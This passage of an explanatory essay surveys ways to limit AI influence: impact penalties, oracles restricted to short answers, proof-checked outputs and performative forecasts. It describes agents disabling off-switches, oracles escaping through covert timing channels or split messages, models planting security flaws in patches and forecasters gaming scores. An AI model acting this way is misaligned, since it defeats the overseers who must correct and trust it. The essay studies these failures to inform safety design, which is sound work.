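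The AI is not penalised for effects that fall outside the time horizon. If the comparison covers only one year, the chemist's catalyst, with its ten-year by-product, will seem nearly harmless. *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier post in which Armstrong developed the detection idea, uses a single moment 50 years in the future. A commenter objected that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last one putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, build people with false memories, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. That is a good reply to such a dramatic plan, but the commenter also suggested that the AI could slightly change the odds of some development after the 50 years were up, which is harder to dismiss. Armstrong agreed that adding a second moment ten years later would help, and suggested checking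 the whole interval between the two.

A forecaster that is too accurate also causes problems. An AI with a very accurate model of the atmosphere would predict that nearly anything it does, even moving around, changes the weather. Lindner and colleagues expect such an AI either to do nothing or, if the designers lower the penalty until it acts, to have too little reason to avoid real damage. *low impact* points out that the penalty may stop working altogether, because if every action already changes the weather as much as possible, deliberately causing a hurricane is penalised no more than flapping a butterfly's wings. An AI with a crude model might also behave well throughout its training and lose this restraint later, when its model improves.

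Making the AI worse at prediction is a poor remedy, because it needs to predict its side effects to avoid them. Lindner and colleagues prefer to compare probabilities averaged over all the other small disturbances in the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed. Because the weather is unpredictable anyway, an AI that merely moves around barely changes these averages, while one that deliberately causes a hurricane changes them noticeably. In 2021 they knew of no working method for doing this. It also matters in practice who computes the forecast, since in the original proposal the AI does this itself.

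### Exempting the output

Even with a good measure of influence, the designer still has to choose μ, the weight of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein thought it unsafe to do this in the obvious way, by starting with a penalty so heavy that the AI does nothing and slowly reducing it until the AI does something useful. They argued that a million harmless reductions might be followed by one that took the AI straight from inactivity to dangerous behaviour.

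They also thought there might be no safe setting. People would report and discuss anything a powerful AI did, and that attention could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI itself. In the factory example, suppose news of the modest plan spreads so widely that its R rises from 0.01 to 0.45. The modest plan then beats doing nothing only if μ is below about 1.33, and beats the ambitious plan only if μ is above about 2.22, so no value of μ makes it the best option. As the designers reduce μ from a high value, the AI does nothing until μ drops below about 1.59, and then it follows the ambitious plan and buys up the steel.

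Their solution is to let the AI have a large impact in one specified way. They exempt its message, O, by treating it as given on both sides of the comparison:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

This requires some way for the message to exist when the AI is off, so they add a device that produces random messages. In *Reduced impact AI*, the device is a noisy gas that could type out the same words by chance. This is extremely unlikely, but the formula only needs it to be possible. The post credits Daniel Dewey with noticing that anyone who found a sensible message after the signal had failed would conclude that the AI had started in another way, not that a gas had written it. The formula therefore has to specify that the gas produced the message.

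Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people have built a laser that could destroy it, but they need the AI to tell them where to aim. Under the original penalty, saving the planet counts as an enormous impact. With the message exempt, the AI compares a world in which it sent the coordinates with one in which the gas happened to type the same coordinates. The laser destroys the asteroid in both, so the AI isn't penalised for saving the planet. If the AI also escaped from its room and started building factories, the factories would exist in only one of the two worlds, and the AI would be penalised for them.

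The exemption also covers harmful messages. If the AI sends a blueprint with a hidden flaw, people build the flawed machine in both worlds and the AI incurs no penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their method does not make O safe, and that it confines the risk to the output, "which can still be very dangerous". Armstrong's post had already conceded that the design was mainly a "no back channels for action" AI rather than a reduced-impact one. Here too, the limit on influence restricts which channel the AI can use, and allows anything that readers do in response to the output.

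The penalty still sets a different boundary from a box. Someone who builds a box has to think of each way out, including the covert channels that Lampson doubted anyone could fully list. If the penalty works, it covers every route except O without anyone listing them. In Armstrong's scenario, the AI can move around freely and has the tools to carry out any plan. But for a system that only answers questions, the influence that matters most passes through the exempt message.

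Exempting the results of success from the penalty, instead of the message, does not work much better on its own. *low impact* considers an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. Its designers want people to notice the new colour, so they might exempt all further effects of the cars being pink. But the AI could then use self-replicating pink nanomachines, whose further effects would also be exempt. The designers could try to exempt only the effects that most ways of painting a car would have. The article's counterexample is an AI tasked with shutting down a nuclear power plant, which should try to prevent any release of radioactivity rather than aim for the typical amount.

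Armstrong and Levinstein had two further ideas for getting useful work out of the AI while keeping some control over the content of its message. One is to exempt from the penalty an announcement of success that could also have come about by luck. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or, if it is off, a random process picks one instead. A year later, its owners announce whether the stock did better than all the others. The AI then has to keep the world in which it was on and success was announced similar to the world in which a random pick turned out to be the best. The message is no longer exempt, so the AI is penalised for any harm the message causes beyond the effects of ordinary good luck. This is an improvement, but it works only for results that people had a reasonable chance of getting without the AI, which excludes inventions such as a new kind of factory that nobody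 would find by picking at random.

The other idea divides the message between two AIs. One calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and the other its vertical coordinate, and each acts as if the other were off. Either coordinate alone would make the laser miss, so each AI can count its own half as having a low impact. An AI that hid something dangerous in its half would still be penalised. The scheme fails if the AIs can see each other working, because each then has to act on an assumption it can see is false.

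### Penalising lost options

Later researchers built simpler penalties and tested them on small reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by the situations, or states, that become harder or impossible for the agent to reach. A state is more reachable the fewer steps the agent needs to get there. Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of reachability across all states compared with the baseline, with gains counted as zero.

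The averaging changes what the agent does in one test world, where it has to push a box out of its way and no push can be fully undone. A penalty based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state is at its maximum wherever the box ends up, so the agent takes the shortest route and jams the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because a box stuck there makes many more states unreachable. The agent therefore takes a slightly longer route and pushes the box to the side.

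They also tested three baselines. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent tries to stop other people from changing anything. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer can eat it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing from the start, it leaves the sushi alone but may undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because in the baseline the vase falls off and breaks. In a more serious version from *low impact*, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the death rate where it was.

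The third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised for a change only once, so it has no reason to reverse the change afterwards. But the comparison has to include later effects, or an agent that places a vase on the belt will receive no penalty when the vase breaks a few steps later. Krakovna and colleagues found that this baseline, combined with relative reachability, avoided all the bad behaviour they tested for.

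This baseline also has problems. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it would not be penalised for spilling coffee over the seats. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, even if it then closes it, so it has no reason to close it. People would want the agent to undo the side effects of opening the door but not the benefits of rescuing a vase, and none of the three baselines distinguishes between these. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to protect the effects of achieving the goal, while leaving the agent free to reverse other effects.

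Measuring the reachability of every state from every other is feasible only in very small worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the states with a set of extra goals and measured how each action changes the agent's ability to achieve them. They called this attainable utility preservation. For each extra goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect for that goal if it took action a in state s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, then

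PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is now the reward for the main task and λ does the job that μ did before.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains so that people could still correct the agent. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve very little, so disabling its off-switch greatly increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. If the formula penalised only losses, the agent could disable the switch without penalty.

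Looking one step ahead is not enough to catch this. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay on, worth 1 point per step, and each later point counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on its next turn, so the penalty is only 1 point. If the penalty instead measures the difference between doing nothing throughout and doing nothing after disabling the switch, it covers the full gain from avoiding shutdown.

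Turner and colleagues tested several designs in five small grid worlds. With the forward-looking comparison, attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability, in its original form with the plain inaction baseline, failed in two, disabling the off-switch in one and putting the rescued vase back on the belt in the other. They expected it to pass those too if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalised gains.

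More surprisingly, the extra goals didn't need to be related to the side effects. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in the box world as few as five were enough to keep the agent from jamming the box in the corner. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few protects many others. This is good evidence about worlds with a few dozen squares, but in a larger world, where a random goal might concern almost anything, the researchers expected a small number of goals related to the task to work instead. The designers would then be choosing which effects matter, much as they did when they listed the air pressure in Dhaka.

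Researchers have since applied penalties of this kind to agents built on large language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that grant each other favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of these risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Because this penalty targets a specific harm, the designers did not need a general measure of impact. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help the agents find safer ways to grant favours instead of refusing them.

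### Adjusting the penalty from experience

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, took on the problem of how heavy the penalty should be. In their method, published in May 2026, a capable AI agent proposes several actions and scores each by how useful it is. Several weaker overseers, which can be cheaper AI models, then score the same actions. One of the actions is a cautious default, a₀. The penalty for any other action a in situation s is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and for the default:

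Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action that maximises usefulness minus λΔ. The formula follows attainable utility preservation, but any kind of score can replace its Q-values, which nobody can calculate for a language model working in the real world.

The designers choose an acceptable failure rate, α, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = old λ + η(loss − α)

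The loss is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each failure raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one failure, so the system settles at one failure in 20 actions.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

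where λ₀ is the starting value and λ̄ is a level at which the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain. Once λ reaches λ̄, the system always takes the default action, which by assumption does no harm, so λ starts to fall. It can therefore never rise more than one adjustment above λ̄. But λ also works as a running count of failures in excess of the target. Since the count cannot keep growing, the failure rate cannot stay above α. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the extra term is 11/n, or less than 4 percentage points after 300 actions. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

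The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each one, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with varying levels of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, and each saw the patch and four random files from the project. The default was the low-effort patch, which never contained a planted flaw.

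| Rule for choosing a patch | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most useful | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The failure rates stayed close to their targets, as the theorem predicts. But at the 5% target, the system solved only seven more problems than the default did, while the unrestricted agent solved 51 more.

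Choosing at random would have done almost as well. If the system had ignored the overseers and used the most thorough patch one time in 11 and the default otherwise, it would also have deployed flawed patches about 5% of the time, and it would have solved about 13.5% of the problems. Consulting the overseers raised this to 14.3%, a difference of two or three problems out of 300. The overseers may have had trouble spotting the flaws. The penalty also discourages good patches, since it penalises a patch the overseers like much better than the default as heavily as one they like much less.

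The advantage over a random choice is that nobody needs to know in advance how often the agent will misbehave. In another test, the researchers raised the chance of a planted flaw from 20% to 80% for 100 problems and then lowered it again. With a 5% target, the system deployed flawed patches 6.1% of the time during those 100 problems. An alternative method, which had the overseers vote and kept adjusting the standard for acceptance, did so 18.2% of the time.

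The method also reduced the agent's reward less in one of the two text adventure games Overman and Bayati tried, in which players can lie, steal and betray people to get ahead. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a 15% target cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the agent's reward. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut it from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept about three quarters of its reward.

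This approach learns from failures, which avoids the search for a safe value of μ that worried Armstrong and Levinstein. It starts with little or no penalty and raises it only after something has gone wrong. That is reasonable for mistakes people can find and repair, such as bugs, but it offers no protection against a disaster that only has to happen once. Overman and Bayati themselves say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

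The system also has to find out whether each action did harm. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers knew which patches they had tampered with. They proved that the guarantee still holds when this feedback has limited delays and random errors, but if the errors consistently favour the agent, the true failure rate can stay above the target. If nobody notices an effect, or nobody thought to count it as harm, λ ends up at the same value as it would after a safe action.

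## Limiting how many different answers the system can give

A designer who cannot reliably measure a system's influence may still be able to count the answers it could give. If an oracle's message is n bits long, each 0 or 1, there are at most 2ⁿ different messages, and the oracle can only pick one of them. When n is small, a person can read every possible message before anyone switches the oracle on and consider what would happen after each one.

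The number of possible messages doubles with every extra bit, so reviewing them all works only for very short messages. The table gives the time one reviewer would need, spending a minute on each message without breaks.

| Length in bits | Possible messages | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | about half an hour |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 years |
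| 30 | about 1 billion | 2,000 years |

Ordinary text is far beyond this range. A 20-character line using only the 26 letters and a space has about 4 × 10²⁸ possible versions. Most are gibberish, but nobody could check them all to find the ones that aren't.

*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists proposed controls for oracles, including restricting them to yes-or-no answers. Another is resetting the oracle after each question, so that it cannot manipulate its user over a long series of answers.

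### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned this idea into a design called the low-bandwidth oracle. It can choose only from a list of allowed answers, which excludes the message that would free it. The oracle would still prefer to send that message but cannot. For a single question, the design therefore does not require the oracle to have good motives.

It does require every answer in L to be safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a plain yes or no would lead to the oracle's release. For longer answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest harmful message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. This avoids having to read every possible message, but nobody knows what K is, and K also depends on what the reader has already prepared to do. Suppose a company has drawn up two complete factory designs and will build whichever one the oracle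 picks. If one design has a dangerous flaw, a single bit is enough to get that factory built, even though the oracle contributed nothing to the design.

The list supplies only part of the question, and the oracle's reward supplies the rest. In one of their examples, L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. The reward for answer o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

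where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 32 companies, which is as many as 5 bits can distinguish, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 30/31 for the runner-up and 0 for the worst.

Answers to some questions have no obvious score. If L is a list of research projects and people fund only the one that the oracle recommends, they will have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. This judgement can be entirely subjective.

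They also require the reward to be limited to one episode, meaning that the oracle cares only about the reward for its next answer. An oracle that cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that are each safe alone but together lead to its escape. This requirement concerns the oracle's motives, which nobody can confirm by reading the list of allowed answers.

People see the answer before they find out whether it was right, so the answer can affect the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this by rewarding only answers that nobody reads. For the low-bandwidth oracle, they recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", which means that

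argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where both sides look for the best answer o′ in L, and ∅ is a blank answer. In words, the answer that would have been best if the oracle had stayed silent is still the best one once people read what it writes.

Suppose that without a forecast, shares in companies A, B and C would rise by 5%, 3% and 1%. If naming a company adds one percentage point to its gain, the oracle can earn the full reward only by naming A, because naming B would raise B's gain to only 4%. The question is then top answer preserving. If naming a company adds three points, B would gain 6% and overtake A, so the oracle could name either A or B and be right. If it adds five points, the oracle could name any of the three. A top answer preserving question therefore limits how far the oracle can steer the result, but the forecast still pushes up the price of A.

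### Safe halves of an unsafe message

A cautious designer might decide that 5 bits is the longest message that is certainly safe, and then face a question with 1,024 possible answers. Picking one takes 10 bits, so the designer might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that this is safe only if someone can check the first half of the answer before asking for the rest.

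For example, suppose one of 1,024 files has a fault, and the files are split evenly among 32 folders. One oracle names a folder. Engineers test that folder, confirm that the fault is there, reward the oracle and shut it down. They then ask the other oracle which file in the folder has the fault. The engineers have asked two separate 5-bit questions, and they settled the first oracle's reward before asking the second question.

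Now suppose the answer is a 10-bit code for a lock that gives no sign when only half the code is right. Nobody can judge the first 5 bits until the last 5 arrive, so both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when people read the combined message. If some 10-bit message would persuade its reader to release both oracles, one can send the first half and the other the second. Even if a reviewer was right to approve each of the 32 messages in L, the reader receives one of the 1,024 pairs in L × L, which the reviewer never checked.

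With numbers this small, the reviewer could examine all 1,024 pairs in 17 hours. But if all the pairs were safe, a single 10-bit oracle would be enough. Splitting the question saves work only if the reviewer skips the essential step of examining the pairs.

Keeping the two oracles apart may not help much, because two copies of the same system, given the same question, could each work out the same harmful message and send the half they were asked for. Armstrong and Levinstein split the laser's coordinates between two AIs for a good purpose, but splitting works equally well for a harmful message.

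The information in the answers also adds up over time. An oracle limited to 5 bits per answer has sent 300 bits after 60 answers, enough for a short paragraph. Because the limit applies to each answer, designers need another rule to limit the total.

### How much one bit can decide

Limiting the number of bits in an oracle's answer limits how many alternatives it can choose between, but not how much the choice matters. An n-bit answer can lead to at most 2ⁿ courses of events, one for each possible message, but these can differ from each other by any amount. Choosing a wall colour from a chart of 1,024 takes 10 bits, whereas telling an engineer whether a bridge design is sound takes only one.

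Yudkowsky makes this point in a dialogue between Alice, who thinks oracles are fairly safe, and Bob, who doesn't. Alice proposes an oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. As Bob raises objections, she adds three layers of simulation around it and finally cuts its answers to a few bits. Bob points out that the oracle could also use the timing of its replies as a covert channel, and Alice says they would control the timing. Bob then asks what interesting thing she could do with a few bits. She suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of the danger it faces from AI.

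Alice can inspect both possible messages in a second and will find nothing wrong with either. But if governments follow the answer, this one bit could affect everyone alive. Bob replies that an oracle with the wrong goals might use any answer to steer the future towards a hostile AI. Alice doubts that it could coordinate with AIs that do not exist yet, and Bob insists that it could, without giving the argument. Even if Alice is right, the danger remains, because an oracle with the wrong goals might prefer what happens under the worse policy.

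Suppose people are choosing between two policies, one better than the other by an amount D, and would pick the better one without help with probability p. An oracle that always picks the better policy improves the expected result by (1 − p)D, and one that always picks the worse policy reduces it by pD. If people would have been guessing (p = 0.5), the possible gain and loss are both D/2. If they would have been right nine times out of ten (p = 0.9), the possible gain is 0.1D and the possible loss is 0.9D.

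If q is the probability that the oracle is honest, following its advice is worthwhile only when q(1 − p) > (1 − q)p, which simplifies to q > p. People should therefore follow the oracle only if they trust it more than their own judgement. This condition doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so cutting the answer to one bit gives them no extra reason to trust the oracle.

The limit still prevents the oracle from proposing a third policy or arguing for its choice. If people have studied both policies and would accept either, the worst the oracle can do is pick the less good one. A short list of answers is therefore most useful when people understand the options but cannot rank them. This reasonably describes a choice between two well-tested medicines, but it fits Alice's question poorly because people might not know whether either policy was acceptable.

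### A bit that the oracle cannot fake

Alice's last proposal is an oracle that produces only proofs. People choose a theorem in advance, and the oracle tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The proof goes to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker and the proof, so nobody reads the proof.

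The output is still one bit, but the oracle now has much less control over it. When Alice asked about the two policies, the oracle could have given either answer whatever the truth was. Here, if the checker works, a 1 shows that the theorem is provable, but a 0 might mean that there is no proof, that the oracle did not find one, or that it withheld one. People could also ask for a proof that the theorem is false, but the oracle could withhold that as well. Withholding proofs can also influence research, since people who keep getting 0 for one line of work may give it up for another.

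Computer scientists call the checker's half of this arrangement soundness. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* applies it to language models by training them to prove to a verifying program, through an exchange of messages, that their answers are correct. A model's accuracy is normally an average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Soundness covers every question and holds for any model, including one that is trying to cheat.

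Bob agrees that the complete system might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world.

Bob's test of usefulness is unusually demanding. He wants an oracle that could prevent a disaster caused by other AI systems, and he does not think general progress in mathematics would do that. In his own field, the mathematics of AI safety, researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove, and most of their work is thinking up theorems. Bob estimates that if mathematicians had always had Alice's machine, some fields would be decades ahead, but his would be ahead by only a week or a month. When Alice asks whether the oracle could also suggest theorems, Bob objects that this would give it a rich output channel again.

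Bob is right that the machine helps only people who can already state exactly what they want to know, but it isn't useless to those with more ordinary aims. A company that has written an aircraft's control software, for example, would gain a great deal from a trustworthy output of 1 confirming that the software met its specification.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, its mathematical library, certified it as correct the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge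 released the whole proof, whereas Alice's oracle would have released only the checker's verdict.

The verdict alone would have told mathematicians little they did not already believe. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes that they had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Certainty would have been somewhat useful, because many published results depend on that assumption. But the thermite would have destroyed the method. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

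Readers have already begun to use the method in ways that an answer of just "1" would not have allowed. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the core of the argument in 15 steps, which link the prime numbers to curves and functions from other parts of number theory. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math extended the method to a broader family of functions, taking three other theorems as given. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes both developments.

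The full proof is a much wider channel. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives the proof file's size as more than 61.5 billion bytes, or about 490 billion bits, so no reviewer could read every possible file of that size. One of the independent checks rebuilt the file on an isolated machine and got the same result byte for byte.

The theorem determines the checker's verdict but leaves whoever writes the proof almost free to choose the text. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two new versions, one with about 300,000 lines and the other with about 76,000. The longest of the three proofs is more than 200 times the length of the shortest, but the checker would give each of them a 1.

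In a post quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge described the original proof code as "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, the code had more than 175,000 files, only one of which had any comments, and the final argument took up 6.6% of the whole. Most of the rest built up the mathematics that the argument relied on. A checker confirms that the theorem follows, but a text of that size could contain almost anything else.

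One danger is that the text might act on a computer. Mint reports that the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, which isolated them from any malicious code in the original files. Another danger is that an AI might use a bug in the checker to pass off a false proof. Sarma and Hay similarly worried in 2017 that a general AI might exploit flaws in a mathematical component to mislead its user.

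Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean has had bugs. But programmers have written versions of its core in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

These precautions protect the verdict and the computers, but they do not limit how the proof influences its readers. The theorem may have many proofs, and the one that Alpöge and Claude found will affect which ideas mathematicians study next. Most mathematicians would presumably welcome this influence, but Alice's one-bit oracle would not have had it, and requiring a proof to be valid does not limit how much influence it can have.

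In principle, a designer could remove the oracle's choice of proof by asking for the shortest one and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically. Only one text would then be acceptable, however long it was. But the oracle would also have to prove that no shorter proof exists, which could be much harder than proving the theorem.

### Answers that come with a proof

Many people need more than a bare 0 or 1 to act on. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise they call proof-carrying output. The AI returns an answer with a proof that the answer obeys a published rule, and people use the answer only if an independent checker accepts the proof.

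The rule is a test, φ, that a computer can always finish with a yes or a no. A named authority publishes it. If x stands for the signed inputs and y for the AI's answer, the answer complies with the rule when

φ(x, y) = 1

In a simple tax case, x would be a signed statement of someone's income, y would be the tax due, and φ would check y against the calculation that the law requires. Only one amount would pass, so the AI can either supply it or fail to, just as the provability oracle can either supply a proof or fail to. This is true even though the amount might take 20 bits to write down. With a checker in place, the number of answers that would pass matters more than the length of the answer.

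Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. The car example uses a logic for stating rules about quantities that change over time, such as speed. Such a rule might require the car to obey the speed limit and keep a certain distance from the vehicle in front. Far more answers would pass than in the tax case, and they could include ones that take the passenger to the wrong town.

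The scheme also keeps people accountable for the answers they use. Before acting on an answer, the user has to record a commitment to the question, the rule, the answer, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The commitment fixes these details without revealing them. It goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes, and the user reveals the commitment's contents only if there is an audit. Users can't later deny what they relied on or swap in a different proof.

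The checker guarantees that the answer and the inputs fit the rule. Avni and colleagues explicitly leave out of scope whether the inputs are genuine, whether the rule is correct, and any answer in free-form prose. If someone understates their income, the AI can produce a valid proof of the wrong tax bill. If the authority has made a mistake in the rule, the AI can prove that its answer follows the mistaken rule. Excluding prose rules out most of what people ask chatbots for, including the kind of argument that changed opinions and donations in the persuasion experiments.

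How well this works therefore depends a lot on who writes the rule. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar system in which AI agents prove facts to each other, such as that a figure is below a cap. If agents could write their own rules, an agent that an attacker had taken over could register a cap of 2³¹, or about 2 billion, and comply with it. The system therefore accepts only rules signed with a governance key, and a simple program with no language model checks the signature every time it reads a rule.

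Such schemes are attractive partly because nobody has to understand how the AI works. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes certificates for agents' actions and places no restrictions on how developers build the agents. But this also means the schemes do nothing to improve the AI itself. *may june 2025 progress in guaranteed safe ai* (2025) makes this objection to "trustless alignment", a proposal to make AI safe by independently validating all of its outputs. The newsletter calls this boxing, because it polices the boundary between the AI and the world.

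Proof-carrying output seems to be an access limit with an unusually precise test for which answers may pass. The designers could try to turn it into an influence limit by writing a rule about an answer's effects, but the proof would then need a mathematical model of how the world responds to the answer, and would be only as reliable as that model.

Even a correct rule can have the same problem as the two 5-bit oracles. Suppose a rule allows an agent to make any payment of up to $100. The agent could make 1,000 payments of $100, each with a valid proof, and spend $100,000. To prevent this, the authority would have to write a rule that also limits the running total, and decide whether several agents should share that limit.

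## Training a system so that its effects do not shape its answers

Training can remove a system's incentive to use its influence while leaving the influence in place. An oracle trained this way may still move share prices when it publishes a forecast, but its training never rewards it for choosing a forecast because of that movement. Impact penalties and short lists of allowed answers, by contrast, are meant to reduce the influence itself.

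### Forecasts that come true because people read them

A self-fulfilling prediction becomes true, or truer, because people learn of it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk that a customer will default on a loan. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The term also covers predictions that defeat themselves, as when a crime forecast brings extra police to a district and they deter the crime.

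An accurate performative prediction has to account for its own effect on the outcome. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that such predictions exist, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that they can always be found efficiently. It also warns that they are not always desirable. One difficulty is that several different predictions may each come true if made, with very different results.

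Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate when f(p) = p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Nothing about the bank itself determines which of these the AI should publish.

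The AI's reward may determine it instead. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. One example is the quadratic score, 2s − p² − (1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability of the event and s is the probability the forecast gave to whatever happened. The quadratic score gives these results for the newspaper's AI.

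| Published chance of a run | Actual chance once people read it | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% gets the highest score, so an AI that tries only to maximize its score will announce that a bank run is certain. This slightly overstates the probability of a run, and it is also the worst forecast the AI could give the bank's customers. It scores best because the quadratic score rewards confident forecasts that come true, and the announcement itself makes a run very likely.

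*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that any system that chooses its predictions for their accuracy has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Highly predictable worlds are not generally good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones. The paper does not claim that trained models will generally behave this way. When a model is trained on old text, its predictions cannot change that text, so the training neither rewards nor discourages taking its own influence into account.

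A better scoring rule solves only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that when there are two possible outcomes, some rules keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an accurate one. But if several forecasts would each come true if made, those rules still favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even that the best-scoring forecast is close to accurate.

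Another remedy is training that treats the outcome as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues studied models that are retrained repeatedly, each time on the outcomes that followed the previous model's predictions. The training fits each new model to those outcomes and doesn't reward it for changing them. If the newspaper's first forecast is 50%, the chance of a run becomes 47.6%, so the next forecast is 47.6%, and the forecasts gradually fall to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the next is 71.8%, and the forecasts rise to 90%.

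Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that this could be safer, because the AI ends up with an honest forecast without choosing among the honest forecasts to serve any goal. That seems right, but if the first guess happens to be above 60%, the forecasts can still cause a run on the bank that nobody, including the AI, was aiming for.

### The counterfactual oracle

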